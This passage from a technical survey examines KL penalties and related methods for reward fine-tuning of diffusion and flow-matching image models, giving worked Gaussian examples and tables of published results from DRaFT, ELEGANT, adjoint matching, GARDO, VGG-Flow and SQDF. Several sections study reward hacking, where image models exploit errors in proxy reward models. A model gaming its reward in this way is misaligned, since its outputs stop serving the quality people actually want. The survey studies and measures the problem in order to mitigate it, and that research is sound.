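The trade-off is easy to calculate when the "image" is a single number $x$ with a standard normal base distribution and the reward is $x$ itself. The tilted density is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2 + x/\lambda}$, so the tilted distribution is normal with mean $1/\lambda$ and variance 1. Its KL from the base is $1/(2\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mean reward rises by 2 for a KL of 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it rises by 10 for a KL of 50, so five times the gain requires 25 times the divergence.

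The outputs in this example stay as varied as before because the reward is linear, so it shifts them all by the same amount. A reward with a peak narrows the distribution, and a penalty slows this loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it. If the reward is $-x^2$, the tilted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.45 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.22 for $\lambda = 0.1$, compared with 1 for the base.

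### A KL budget does not find the reward model's errors

Now suppose the image has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a standard normal base distribution. The reward is $x_1 + x_2$, but true quality is $x_1 - x_2^2/4$. Here $x_2$ is a quirk, such as colour saturation, that does little harm unless there is a lot of it. Under the penalty, both means move from 0 to $m = 1/\lambda$. The KL is then $m^2$, and the average quality changes by $m - m^2/4$.

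| $\lambda$ | Reward gain | KL | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 100 | −15 |

The penalty is the same for a shift in $x_1$ as for an equal shift in $x_2$, so it never changes the ratio between the two shifts. Gradient ascent without a penalty would pass through the same distributions, and stopping it at the right moment would give the same peak quality. In this example, the penalty's advantage is that the model stays at the peak if $\lambda$ is right. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the quality gain is $d(1 - d/4)$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues measured for language models.

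Limiting the KL also does little to preserve diversity. If the generator keeps a random half of the base model's images, the KL is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. A KL of 50 would allow it to keep as little as one part in $5 \times 10^{21}$ of what the base model produces. The KL depends on how improbable the new outputs were under the base model, and a narrow set of ordinary images is not very improbable.

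*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that the KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but that at comparable rewards, penalized and unpenalized runs showed similar reward hacking. This matches the prediction of the two-coordinate example.

Flow-GRPO's results suggest the opposite. Zhu and colleagues list scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training with this sampling-based method, with and without a KL penalty. The two training rewards were GenEval and a test of how accurately the image renders requested text. The three right-hand columns show scores that were not used as training rewards.

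| Training reward | KL penalty | Training reward reached | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 0.87 | 22.34 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 5.25 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 5.13 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 5.32 |

At equal training reward, the penalized models did much better on every held-out score. One likely reason is that these rewards have a ceiling. An image either contains the four requested clocks or it doesn't, and many distributions score 0.95. Without a penalty, the model can drift among these distributions without lowering its reward, while the penalty favours the one closest to the base model. The penalty also suppresses the random movement that noisy score-function estimates cause.

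Gradient-based training has less of this random movement to suppress, and its usual rewards have no such ceiling. So, at equal reward, we should expect a penalty to help DRaFT less than it helped Flow-GRPO, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

### A test with a known true reward

The argument for a penalty is strongest when the reward model is accurate near the base distribution and wrong elsewhere. Uehara and colleagues tested such a case on eight-letter DNA sequences, where the true reward is how strongly a sequence binds to human transcription factors. They knew the true values but optimized a neural network fitted to part of the data. The pretrained generator averaged 0.45 on this proxy.

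| Method | Uses the reward gradient | KL penalty | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Random truncation, as in AlignProp | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Last 20% of the chain only | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| PPO | No | Yes | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT, the method of Uehara and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 0.989 | 0.88 |

With the KL penalty, proxy reward was about 0.01 lower and true reward was 0.12 higher. Truncation made almost no difference. ELEGANT also had a higher true reward than PPO at nearly the same proxy reward, with a reported uncertainty of 0.01 on each true score. When both methods used the same penalty weight, the reward gradient did not make overoptimization worse.

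These results support only limited conclusions about images. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, and without a penalty the model produced the same one every time, so its true reward depends on which sequence happened to score highest on the proxy. The table also compares only finished runs, and an early checkpoint of the unpenalized model, taken when its proxy reward was 0.989, might also have had a true reward near 0.88.

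Diversity fell even with the penalty. In another comparison, with $\lambda = 0.005$, ELEGANT and PPO both reached a proxy reward of 0.98. Two generated sequences differed by an average of 5.3 edits for the base model, 2.5 for ELEGANT and 2.2 for PPO. ELEGANT's path KL was 82 and PPO's was 110.

Those values suggest that the path bound can be loose. If the base model produced all 65,536 sequences equally often, a model that always produced the same one would have a KL of only 11.1 between final sequences. The comparison is rough because the base model does not produce them equally often and the diffusion process runs on continuous values. Still, much of the penalty probably falls on differences in the path that do not appear in the final sequence.

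No one has the true reward for images. Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score using ELEGANT, which includes a KL penalty. ELEGANT kept a lower KL than the unpenalized version throughout training, as a KL penalty is bound to do. It also learned much faster than PPO with a penalty, so the penalty did not remove the speed advantage of reward gradients.

### The price of choosing λ

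Jena and colleagues ran the main sweep of KL strength for truncated reward gradients in 2024. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT-1 on 50,000 prompts, using either PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. They tried KL strengths of $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so a full sweep over both models and both rewards takes 1,024 GPU-hours.

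SDXL's images looked best at $\lambda = 10$, and Stable Diffusion 1.4's looked best at $\lambda = 0.1$. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at values like 10, even though training changed only its LoRA weights. A setting found on a small model may therefore be useless on a larger one. The two setups also used different samplers and guidance strengths, so model size may not account for the whole hundredfold difference.

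The optimum for a very large $\lambda$ is the base model, so a stronger penalty should not break a model. The breakdown must be a failure of training rather than overoptimization. The gradient of a squared penalty grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so at an unchanged learning rate the updates can overshoot the base model and grow. This is the first cause I would suspect for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Jena and colleagues do not test what caused the breakdown.

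They also criticize the penalty for restraining every sampling step equally. The early steps settle an image's content, so preserving variety means keeping those steps close to the base model and leaving the late ones free to improve the image. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, does this at sampling time and gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity in their tests.

However, their experiments do not really test this criticism. K was 1, so the penalty's gradient reached only the last step, which they say needs the least restraint. A penalty with gradients at the early steps might have preserved more variety.

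Their other criticism is "reference mismatch", where the base model differs from what people want in ways that fine-tuning is supposed to change. If people prefer sharper pictures than the base model makes, every step towards sharpness adds to the penalty. In the single-number example, the entire KL came from moving the mean, since the spread did not change.

FID measured against the base model's images has the same fault. Jena and colleagues therefore propose comparing only the spread of the image features along their principal axes, ignoring where the centre lies and which way the axes point.

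In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show how a KL penalty can limit learning by holding a model close to a base that does the task poorly. They used sampling-based training to teach Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects on request. The base model was right 28% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 77% without a penalty, 56% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 41% with a weight of 0.04. On requests for ten objects, which the base model almost never got right, the unpenalized model reached 28% and the most heavily penalized one 9%.

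### The bias from the starting noise

Even a perfect optimizer would usually miss the tilted distribution if it penalized the path KL. The derivation above lets $q$ be any distribution over images, but fine-tuning changes only the denoising steps and leaves the distribution of starting noise fixed. The best it can do is tilt the images separately for each starting noise:

$$p^*(x_0|x_T) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_0|x_T)\,e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}}{Z(x_T)}, \qquad Z(x_T) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}\,\middle|\,x_T\right]$$

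The factor $Z(x_T)$ depends on the starting noise. It is large for noises that tend to lead to good images, so dividing by it removes some of the extra probability those images should receive.

For example, suppose the base sampler produces $x_0 = \rho x_T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$, where $z$ is fresh normal noise and $\rho$ measures how much of the starting noise survives in the image. The base distribution of $x_0$ is standard normal for any $\rho$. Fine-tuning with reward $x_0$ moves the mean to $(1-\rho^2)/\lambda$ instead of the intended $1/\lambda$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the mean reward rises by only 19% of the intended amount, and the fine-tuned model's path KL is 5.3 times the KL between its images and the base model's.

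At $\rho = 1$, the sampler is deterministic and fine-tuning does not change the model. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Adjoint Matching* that this bias is probably why KL regularization has rarely been used to fine-tune diffusion models, though it is common in language models.

In this example, a smaller $\lambda$ would fully correct the shortfall, but with other rewards, the bias changes which images the model produces. Suppose the starting noise determines whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and cats score one point higher. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the tilted distribution has 88% cats, but the biased distribution still has 50%, because fine-tuning cannot make starting noise that gives a dog give a cat instead without an enormous path KL. The biased result may be better for someone who wants variety.

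ELEGANT removes the bias by changing the distribution of starting noise as well. Multiplying the probability of each $x_T$ by $Z(x_T)$ cancels the unwanted division. In the Gaussian example, this moves the mean of $x_T$ to $\rho/\lambda$, which adds $\rho^2/\lambda$ to the mean of $x_0$ and brings it to $1/\lambda$.

To make this correction, Uehara and colleagues first sample from the base model and fit a network that predicts the value of each starting noise. They then train a second diffusion process to produce starting noise from the new distribution, before fine-tuning the denoising steps. For small $\lambda$, the exponentials make the first stage numerically unstable, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the plain reward instead. This substitute is exact only if the reward varies around its prediction in the same way for every starting noise. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models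 via stochastic control* (2024) treats the approach rigorously and extends it to other measures of divergence.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve this more simply by making $\rho$ zero. During training, they add so much fresh noise in the early sampling steps that the finished image retains no information about $x_T$. $Z(x_T)$ is then the same for every starting noise, so the bias disappears. They call this a memoryless noise schedule. For diffusion models, it corresponds to the original DDPM sampler, while flow-matching models need a new sampler. After training, the model can go back to a deterministic sampler and still produce the tilted distribution.

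This schedule also determines how heavily the penalty should weigh each step. For a flow-matching model, let $\sigma$ be the share of noise in the current array. Their formulas then give a path KL, per unit of sampling time, of

$$\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

The penalty for a given change in velocity is 0.11 at $\sigma = 0.9$, 1 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 9 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The penalty that leads to the tilted distribution is therefore weakest in the early steps. Jena and colleagues recommend the opposite because they want to keep low-scoring kinds of images, which exact tilting lets the model stop producing.

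The schedule has practical drawbacks. Its noise is theoretically infinite at the start, so an implementation has to cap it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) warns that this much early noise can concentrate training on very noisy states and weaken the reward signal. According to *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025), a scaled-down version of the schedule still erases the starting noise and lets the model move further from the base near the end of sampling. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the unscaled schedule allows an exact switch to any other sampler afterwards.

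They also varied the penalty's strength while training on ImageReward with adjoint matching, which uses the reward gradient. HPSv2 is a held-out metric in this experiment.

| Model | $\lambda$ | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Adjoint matching | 0.001 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching | 0.0004 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint matching | 0.00008 | 24.49 | 37.24 |
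| DRaFT-1 | No penalty | 24.37 | 27.39 |

The most weakly penalized model matched DRaFT-1's held-out score with considerably more diversity. This result is more favorable to penalizing reward gradients than the two-coordinate example would suggest, although the methods also compute the update differently. Making the penalty 12.5 times weaker changed the results surprisingly little. Training may have ended before the weaker penalties took full effect, in which case early stopping accounts for some of the diversity.

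### Penalties that change during training

A fixed penalty hinders training most at the start, when the model has a lot to learn and has not yet begun to exploit the reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty on each image by that image's reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model can then change low-scoring images freely, while the penalty limits changes to high-scoring ones. In their ablation, this sped up training with little visible loss of quality.

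They also change the penalty's reference to the base model with classifier-free guidance. Their fine-tuned model samples without guidance, and the base model's images are much worse without it, so an ordinary penalty would pull the model towards poor images. Using the guided base model removes this source of reference mismatch, though not every source. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.93 and PickScore from 22.34 to 22.48, but their main results include no measure of diversity.

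GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the images in each batch. It selects images whose rank on the training reward is suspiciously high compared with their ranks on two other reward models. It also resets the reference model to the current model whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. The results below are for 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer preference model that none of the runs optimized.

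| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, fixed penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The fixed penalty preserved quality and diversity but reduced the GenEval gain by about two-fifths. GARDO kept the whole gain and avoided most of the damage. A separate bonus for images that differ from the others in their group contributed to this result, and it accounts for all of GARDO's advantage in diversity over the base model.

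Resetting the reference weakens the penalty more than it may seem to. Suppose training reaches the tilted distribution before each reset. The first round multiplies the base probabilities by $e^{r/\lambda}$, the next round multiplies the result by $e^{r/\lambda}$ again, and after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(x|c) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x|c)\,e^{kr(x,c)/\lambda}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed penalty of weight $\lambda/k$. In the single-number example, five rounds at $\lambda = 0.5$ move the mean to 10, at a KL of 50 from the starting model, as a fixed penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ would. Each round moves the mean by only 2, but the model keeps moving for as long as the resets continue.

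Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of drift. Their main loss uses a second, moving reference, and when it followed the model too quickly, a model trained on text rendering ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds. They therefore also keep a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The reference can move during training without changing the target distribution. Blessing, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Constrained Measure Transport in Path Space for Stochastic Optimal Control*, approach a fixed target through a series of intermediate distributions, limiting the size of each move. They report better results on several control problems, including fine-tuning diffusion models. This helps the optimizer reach the target more reliably, but the result will still exploit the reward model if the target does.

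Zhu and colleagues and He and colleagues tested their adaptive penalties only with sampling-based training, so it is unknown how well the penalties would restrain DRaFT or AlignProp. If the penalty is $r(x)D(x)$, where $D$ is the squared difference between the networks, its gradient is $r\nabla D + D\nabla r$. The second term would push the reward down, so one would have to treat $r$ as a constant during backpropagation. Batch size would also need attention with GARDO, which ranks images within a batch. DRaFT's updates used only 16 images for HPSv2, so a tenth of the batch would be one or two images.

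## Can the reward gradient aim at a distribution instead of a maximum?

In principle it can. Adjoint matching, residual ∇-DB and SQDF use the reward gradient to aim at the tilted distribution, and VGG-Flow uses it to aim at a different spread-out optimum. In most published comparisons, these methods lose less diversity than DRaFT and ReFL for the same reward. However, all except adjoint matching rely on a rough estimate of a quantity they need, so they aim at a somewhat different distribution than intended. Much of the diversity they keep probably comes from holding the early sampling steps close to the base model.

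### What each sampling step has to aim for

To sample from the tilted distribution, the network has to take into account how promising a half-finished image is. The soft value measures this:

$$V_t(x_t) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r(x_0,c)/\lambda}\,\middle|\,x_t\right]$$

It averages over the images that the base model could still make from $x_t$ and gives the best ones most of the weight. With the DDPM sampler, the ideal network shifts the base model's noise prediction by a multiple of this value's gradient:

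$$\epsilon^*(x_t,c,t) = \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t) - \frac{\sigma_t}{\lambda}\nabla V_t(x_t)$$

Fine-tuning then becomes a regression problem. If $G_t$ is an estimate of $\nabla V_t$ that backpropagation treats as a constant, and $w_t$ is a weight for each step, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \frac{\sigma_t}{\lambda}G_t\right\|^2\right]$$

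Multiplying out the square gives $\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{base}}\|^2$, which is the KL penalty, plus a term that pushes the prediction toward higher reward. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that all four methods minimize a loss of this form. DRaFT and ReFL do too, but without the penalty term. Aiming at the tilted distribution therefore has the same goal as adding a KL penalty to DRaFT. These methods differ in how they estimate $\nabla V_t$, which takes too much compute to calculate exactly.

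### Adjoint matching

Differentiating the soft value gives

$$\nabla V_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tilted}}\left[J_t^{\top}\,\nabla r(x_0)\,\middle|\,x_t\right]$$

where $J_t$ is the derivative of the finished image with respect to $x_t$ along the base model's sampling path. The correct gradient is thus an average over the images that the tilted model would go on to make.

Adjoint matching, the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, estimates this average from one sampling path at a time. It draws the path from the current model with the memoryless noise schedule, computes $a_0 = \nabla r(x_0)$ at the finished image, and carries it back through the frozen base model, one step at a time: $a_i = (\partial x_{i-1}/\partial x_i)^{\top} a_{i-1}$. For a flow-matching model, the loss is

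$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \frac{1-\sigma_i}{\sigma_i}\left\|v_\theta(x_i) - v_{\text{base}}(x_i) + \frac{\sigma_i}{1-\sigma_i}\,\frac{a_i}{\lambda}\right\|^2$$

The leading coefficient is the KL penalty's weight for that step. The loss treats the $a_i$ as constants, so each step trains separately, without storing the whole chain. As the current model approaches the tilted one, the average of $a_i$ approaches the correct gradient. The remaining errors come from the finite number of steps and from sampling noise. The method needs an extra backward pass through the base model at every sampling step.

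### Residual ∇-DB

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each output with probability proportional to a given positive score. One way to train it is to enforce detailed balance, which requires the probability flowing from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ during denoising to equal the probability flowing back when noise is added. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, take the gradient of this condition and subtract the same condition for the base model. The noising process cancels, which leaves the loss

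$$L(\theta) = \left\|\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}G(x_{t-1})\right\|^2$$

$$G(x) = \kappa_t\,\nabla_x r(\hat{x}_0(x)) + g_\phi(x)$$

The reward gradient enters through $\hat{x}_0$, a rough guess at the finished image made with one network call. A second network, $g_\phi$, is meant to learn the errors in this guess. The damping factor $\kappa_t$ rises from nearly 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end. Liu and colleagues add a matching loss for the gradient with respect to $x_t$ and a penalty for moving far from the previous update's predictions. Because the reward can be very uneven, they also average its gradient over three slightly perturbed copies of the guess.

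The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for up to 200 updates with three random seeds and evaluated each method's highest-reward model. Diversity is the variance of DreamSim features, multiplied by 100. FID measures drift from the base model by comparing the two models' images for each prompt.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | FID | HPSv2 | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
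| Base model | 5.83 | 35.91 | 216 | 0.238 | 37.75 | 563 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 32.96 | 312 | 0.252 | 3.49 | 681 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 8.20 | 1,765 | 0.367 | 19.84 | 1,191 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.24 | 1,665 | 0.370 | 18.96 | 1,222 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 6.39 | 1,854 | 0.375 | 21.13 | 1,164 |
| Residual ∇-DB | 7.90 | 29.67 | 317 | 0.353 | 24.39 | 1,000 |

(DDPO's diversity of 3.49 is probably a misprint, because its FID shows little drift.)

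On the aesthetic score, residual ∇-DB lost 3.0 units of diversity per point of reward gained, close to DDPO's 3.5, while ReFL and the two DRaFT variants lost 6.7 to 7.5. But those three methods also reached much higher rewards, where diversity may fall faster per point. Plots of checkpoints saved every five updates allow a comparison at equal reward, and residual ∇-DB kept more diversity there too.

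The HPSv2 result is weaker. Residual ∇-DB achieved 84% of DRaFT-LV's reward gain with 80% of its diversity loss, so the two could easily lie on the same reward-diversity curve. In a third test, with ImageReward, residual ∇-DB had a higher reward and more diversity than DRaFT and ReFL, but those two had barely moved from the base model.

### VGG-Flow

Flow-matching models usually sample deterministically, which makes the path KL infinite. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, avoid this by penalizing the change in velocity directly. VGG-Flow maximizes

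$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^1\|v_\theta - v_{\text{base}}\|^2\,d\sigma\right]$$

At the optimum, $v_\theta = v_{\text{base}} - \nabla V/\lambda$, where $V$ is now the best achievable reward from a given point minus the remaining penalty. A network $G_\phi$ estimates $\nabla V$, and the generator minimizes $\|v_\theta - v_{\text{base}} + G_\phi/\lambda\|^2$. As in residual ∇-DB, $G_\phi$ is the sum of a learned correction and the damped reward gradient, evaluated at a one-call guess of the finished image. One loss trains $G_\phi$ to match the true reward gradient at the finished image, and another trains its values at neighbouring times to be consistent.

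This optimum differs from the tilted distribution. If the base sampler returns its starting noise $x$ unchanged as the image, VGG-Flow's ideal model maps $x$ to the image $y$ that maximizes $r(y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}(y-x)^2$. The model trades reward against distance separately for each starting noise, so the outputs stay spread out. But, as in the earlier cat and dog example, noise that would have given a dog still gives a dog unless a higher-scoring cat is close enough.

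The tests used Stable Diffusion 3 with 20 sampling steps and 400 updates:

| Method | HPSv2 | Diversity | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.280 | 22.42 | 21.81 | 27.81 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 14.08 | 23.19 | 17.71 |
| DRaFT | 0.376 | 15.05 | 23.00 | 19.03 |
| Adjoint matching | 0.359 | 14.11 | 22.78 | 19.70 |
| VGG-Flow | 0.386 | 18.40 | 23.21 | 20.93 |

VGG-Flow and ReFL ended at almost the same rewards, so the comparison is fair. VGG-Flow lost about half as much diversity as ReFL on HPSv2 and about two-thirds as much on PickScore. But it did not stay clearly closer to the base model. Its FID was slightly better than ReFL's on HPSv2 (1,161 against 1,195) and slightly worse on PickScore (1,058 against 997).

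In the VGG-Flow paper, adjoint matching earned less reward than ReFL on HPSv2 and was no more diverse. This conflicts with its original results, in which it kept far more diversity than DRaFT-1 at the same held-out score. Domingo-Enrich co-wrote both papers, so a careless baseline is probably not the reason. Liu and colleagues argue that carrying the gradient back accurately requires smaller sampling steps, which take a lot of compute for large models, so 20 steps may have been too few.

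### SQDF, step by step

Kang and colleagues start from the soft Q-function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. Here the state is $x_t$ and the action is the choice of $x_{t-1}$. Since the reward arrives only at the end, the value of this choice is just the soft value of the array it leads to:

$$Q(x_t, x_{t-1}) = \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}\,\middle|\,x_{t-1}\right]$$

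Computing it would mean finishing many images from every $x_{t-1}$. Earlier methods trained a value network instead, which Kang and colleagues consider notoriously unstable. SQDF makes one guess at the finished image and uses its reward, $Q \approx r(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1}))$. This needs no training and has a gradient. The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\gamma^{t-1}\,r\left(f(x_{t-1})\right) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)\right)\right]$$

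with $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t) + s_t z$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the network sets and $z$ is fresh noise. The reward gradient passes back through the guess $f$ to $x_{t-1}$, and from there through a single call to the network being trained. No chain builds up, however early the step.

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the reward's influence on early steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the first step gets only 0.6% of the last step's weight. Kang and colleagues justify this by arguing that early steps have little influence on the finished image and that the guess is least reliable there. Lee and colleagues reject the first argument because early steps often determine what the image shows. They prefer to see the discount as a way to damp the effect of a bad approximation.

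The function $f$ is a consistency model, a network trained to predict the end of a noisy array's sampling path in one call. The ordinary one-call guess $\hat{x}_0$ averages over the images that $x_{t-1}$ could become, so early in sampling it doesn't look like a real image and the reward model may score it unreliably. A consistency model returns one plausible image instead. Kang and colleagues also tried ordinary sampling as the predictor, and found that two steps worked much better than the one-call guess but four made training unstable.

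Finally, SQDF keeps past samples in a replay buffer and trains on a selection of them. It can do this because the loss works for any $x_t$, including one from an older version of the model. The aim is to keep showing the model rare, varied, high-reward images that it might otherwise stop making.

### What SQDF's experiments support

Two ablations on the aesthetic score give a clearer idea of what the parts do:

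| Version | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

In both cases, the version with more reward has less diversity. These single points could mean only that the consistency model speeds up training and the buffer slows it down a little, and that neither improves the trade-off between reward and diversity. Lee and colleagues also found that training residual ∇-DB on past samples did not help and could make the trade-off worse.

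The discount matters more. Without it ($\gamma = 1$), SQDF learned more slowly at first and eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but its alignment and diversity dropped sharply. When Liu and colleagues removed the damping factor from residual ∇-DB, it learned faster but also lost more diversity and drifted further.

All of SQDF's theory rests on a KL penalty, so the natural control is to add the same penalty to other methods. Kang and colleagues added it to DDPO and DRaFT and varied its strength for all three methods. SQDF reached higher rewards with better alignment and diversity across most of the range. This is good evidence that SQDF as a whole beats a simple penalty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the soft Q-function. The penalized baselines lacked the discount, which the ablation suggests is important. DRaFT also used the DDIM sampler, whose standard deterministic form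 has no finite path KL, so its penalty may not have been equivalent to SQDF's.

In the limited-query test, SEIKO and PPO both ended with poor alignment. The SQDF variant with an exploration bonus reached an aesthetic score of 7.87, an ImageReward of 1.10 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.54, compared with 7.49, −1.08 and 0.32 for the corresponding SEIKO variant.

SQDF outperformed both SEIKO and PPO on all three measures at once, so stopping it earlier or later cannot explain the result. The gap in ImageReward is more than twice SEIKO's standard deviation of 0.96 across seeds. Unlike SQDF, SEIKO sends the reward gradient back through the sampling chain and does not discount early steps.

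SQDF is slow for a gradient-based method. On two RTX 4090 GPUs, an update took about 62 seconds with the aesthetic score and 401 seconds with HPSv2. At those speeds, the full runs would take about 34 hours for the aesthetic score (2,000 updates) and 56 hours for HPSv2 (500 updates).

### The corrections that learn almost nothing

Residual ∇-DB and VGG-Flow both learn a correction to the one-call guess. If the correction were exact, their gradient estimates would be unbiased. Lee and colleagues measured its size during sampling and found it negligible compared with the plain reward gradient. They suggest that training mostly pushes the correction to zero at the finished image and provides little useful signal elsewhere, so it shrinks to almost zero everywhere.

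Removing the correction made training faster and left the trade-offs between reward, diversity and drift about the same. VGG-Flow is a partial exception. In one test, it had a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift with the correction, but needed roughly twice the GPU memory. Its diversity was similar or slightly better without the correction. VGG-Flow also varied more between random seeds than the other methods, so small differences in its results mean little.

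In practice, residual ∇-DB, VGG-Flow and SQDF all use nearly the same signal, the damped reward gradient evaluated at an estimate of the finished image. Any error in that approximation affects all three.

### How the guess changes the target

In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) calculate this kind of error exactly for a simple case. They study guidance, which adds the reward gradient during sampling without changing the model's weights. But a network that learned to reproduce the guided steps perfectly would also reproduce their errors, so the calculation applies to fine-tuning too.

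The "plug-in" method estimates the soft value from a few guesses at the finished image, often just one. For a Gaussian base distribution and a quadratic reward, the average gradient from one random guess equals the reward gradient at the average image. SQDF without its discount and consistency model uses this same gradient. The plug-in gradient is too large, especially early on, because it is based on images the *base* model would make from $x_t$. The correct gradient averages over images the *tilted* model would make, which are already closer to the reward's peak, where the reward gradient is smaller.

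In the earlier example, with a standard normal base distribution and the reward $-x^2$, the exact tilted variance is $1/(1+2/\lambda)$. With plug-in guidance and a deterministic sampler, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formula gives $e^{-2/\lambda}$, which shrinks exponentially as $1/\lambda$ grows. SQDF uses the DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step and so spreads the outputs back out. For that sampler, the same calculation with many small steps gives a variance of $\frac{\lambda}{4}(1-e^{-4/\lambda})$.

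| $\lambda$ | Standard deviation, exact tilt | Plug-in, deterministic sampler | Plug-in, DDPM sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.00005 | 0.16 |

The average output is also wrong. If the reward peaks at 1 instead of 0 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the exact tilted mean is 0.80. Plug-in guidance gives a mean of 0.98 with DDPM and 1.28, which is past the peak, with the deterministic sampler.

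So the approximation weakens SQDF's rationale. Even a perfectly trained model would not produce the tilted distribution, and in this example its variance would be up to 50% too small. A consistency model as the predictor doesn't remove the problem. In the same example without a discount, it gives a standard deviation of 0.33 at $\lambda = 0.5$, slightly worse than the averaged guess. Adding more guesses helps only slowly, because the distance between the outputs with $k$ guesses and with one grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$.

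Dandapanthula and Boffi propose damping the gradient instead. For a Gaussian base distribution, multiplying the gradient by $1/(1+2v_t/\lambda)$ corrects the error exactly, where $v_t$ is the variance of the finished image given $x_t$. In the example, where $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor rises from 0.2 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end. They tested the idea on FLUX.1-dev with a reward for blue pixels. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue.

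SQDF, residual ∇-DB and VGG-Flow already damp the early steps, which is a correction in the right direction. But the correct damping factor depends on $\lambda$ and their schedules do not, so each schedule can correct the error for at most one penalty strength. With $\gamma = 0.9$, SQDF's factor starts at 0.006, far below the correct value of 0.2 in this example.

### Where the diversity may really come from

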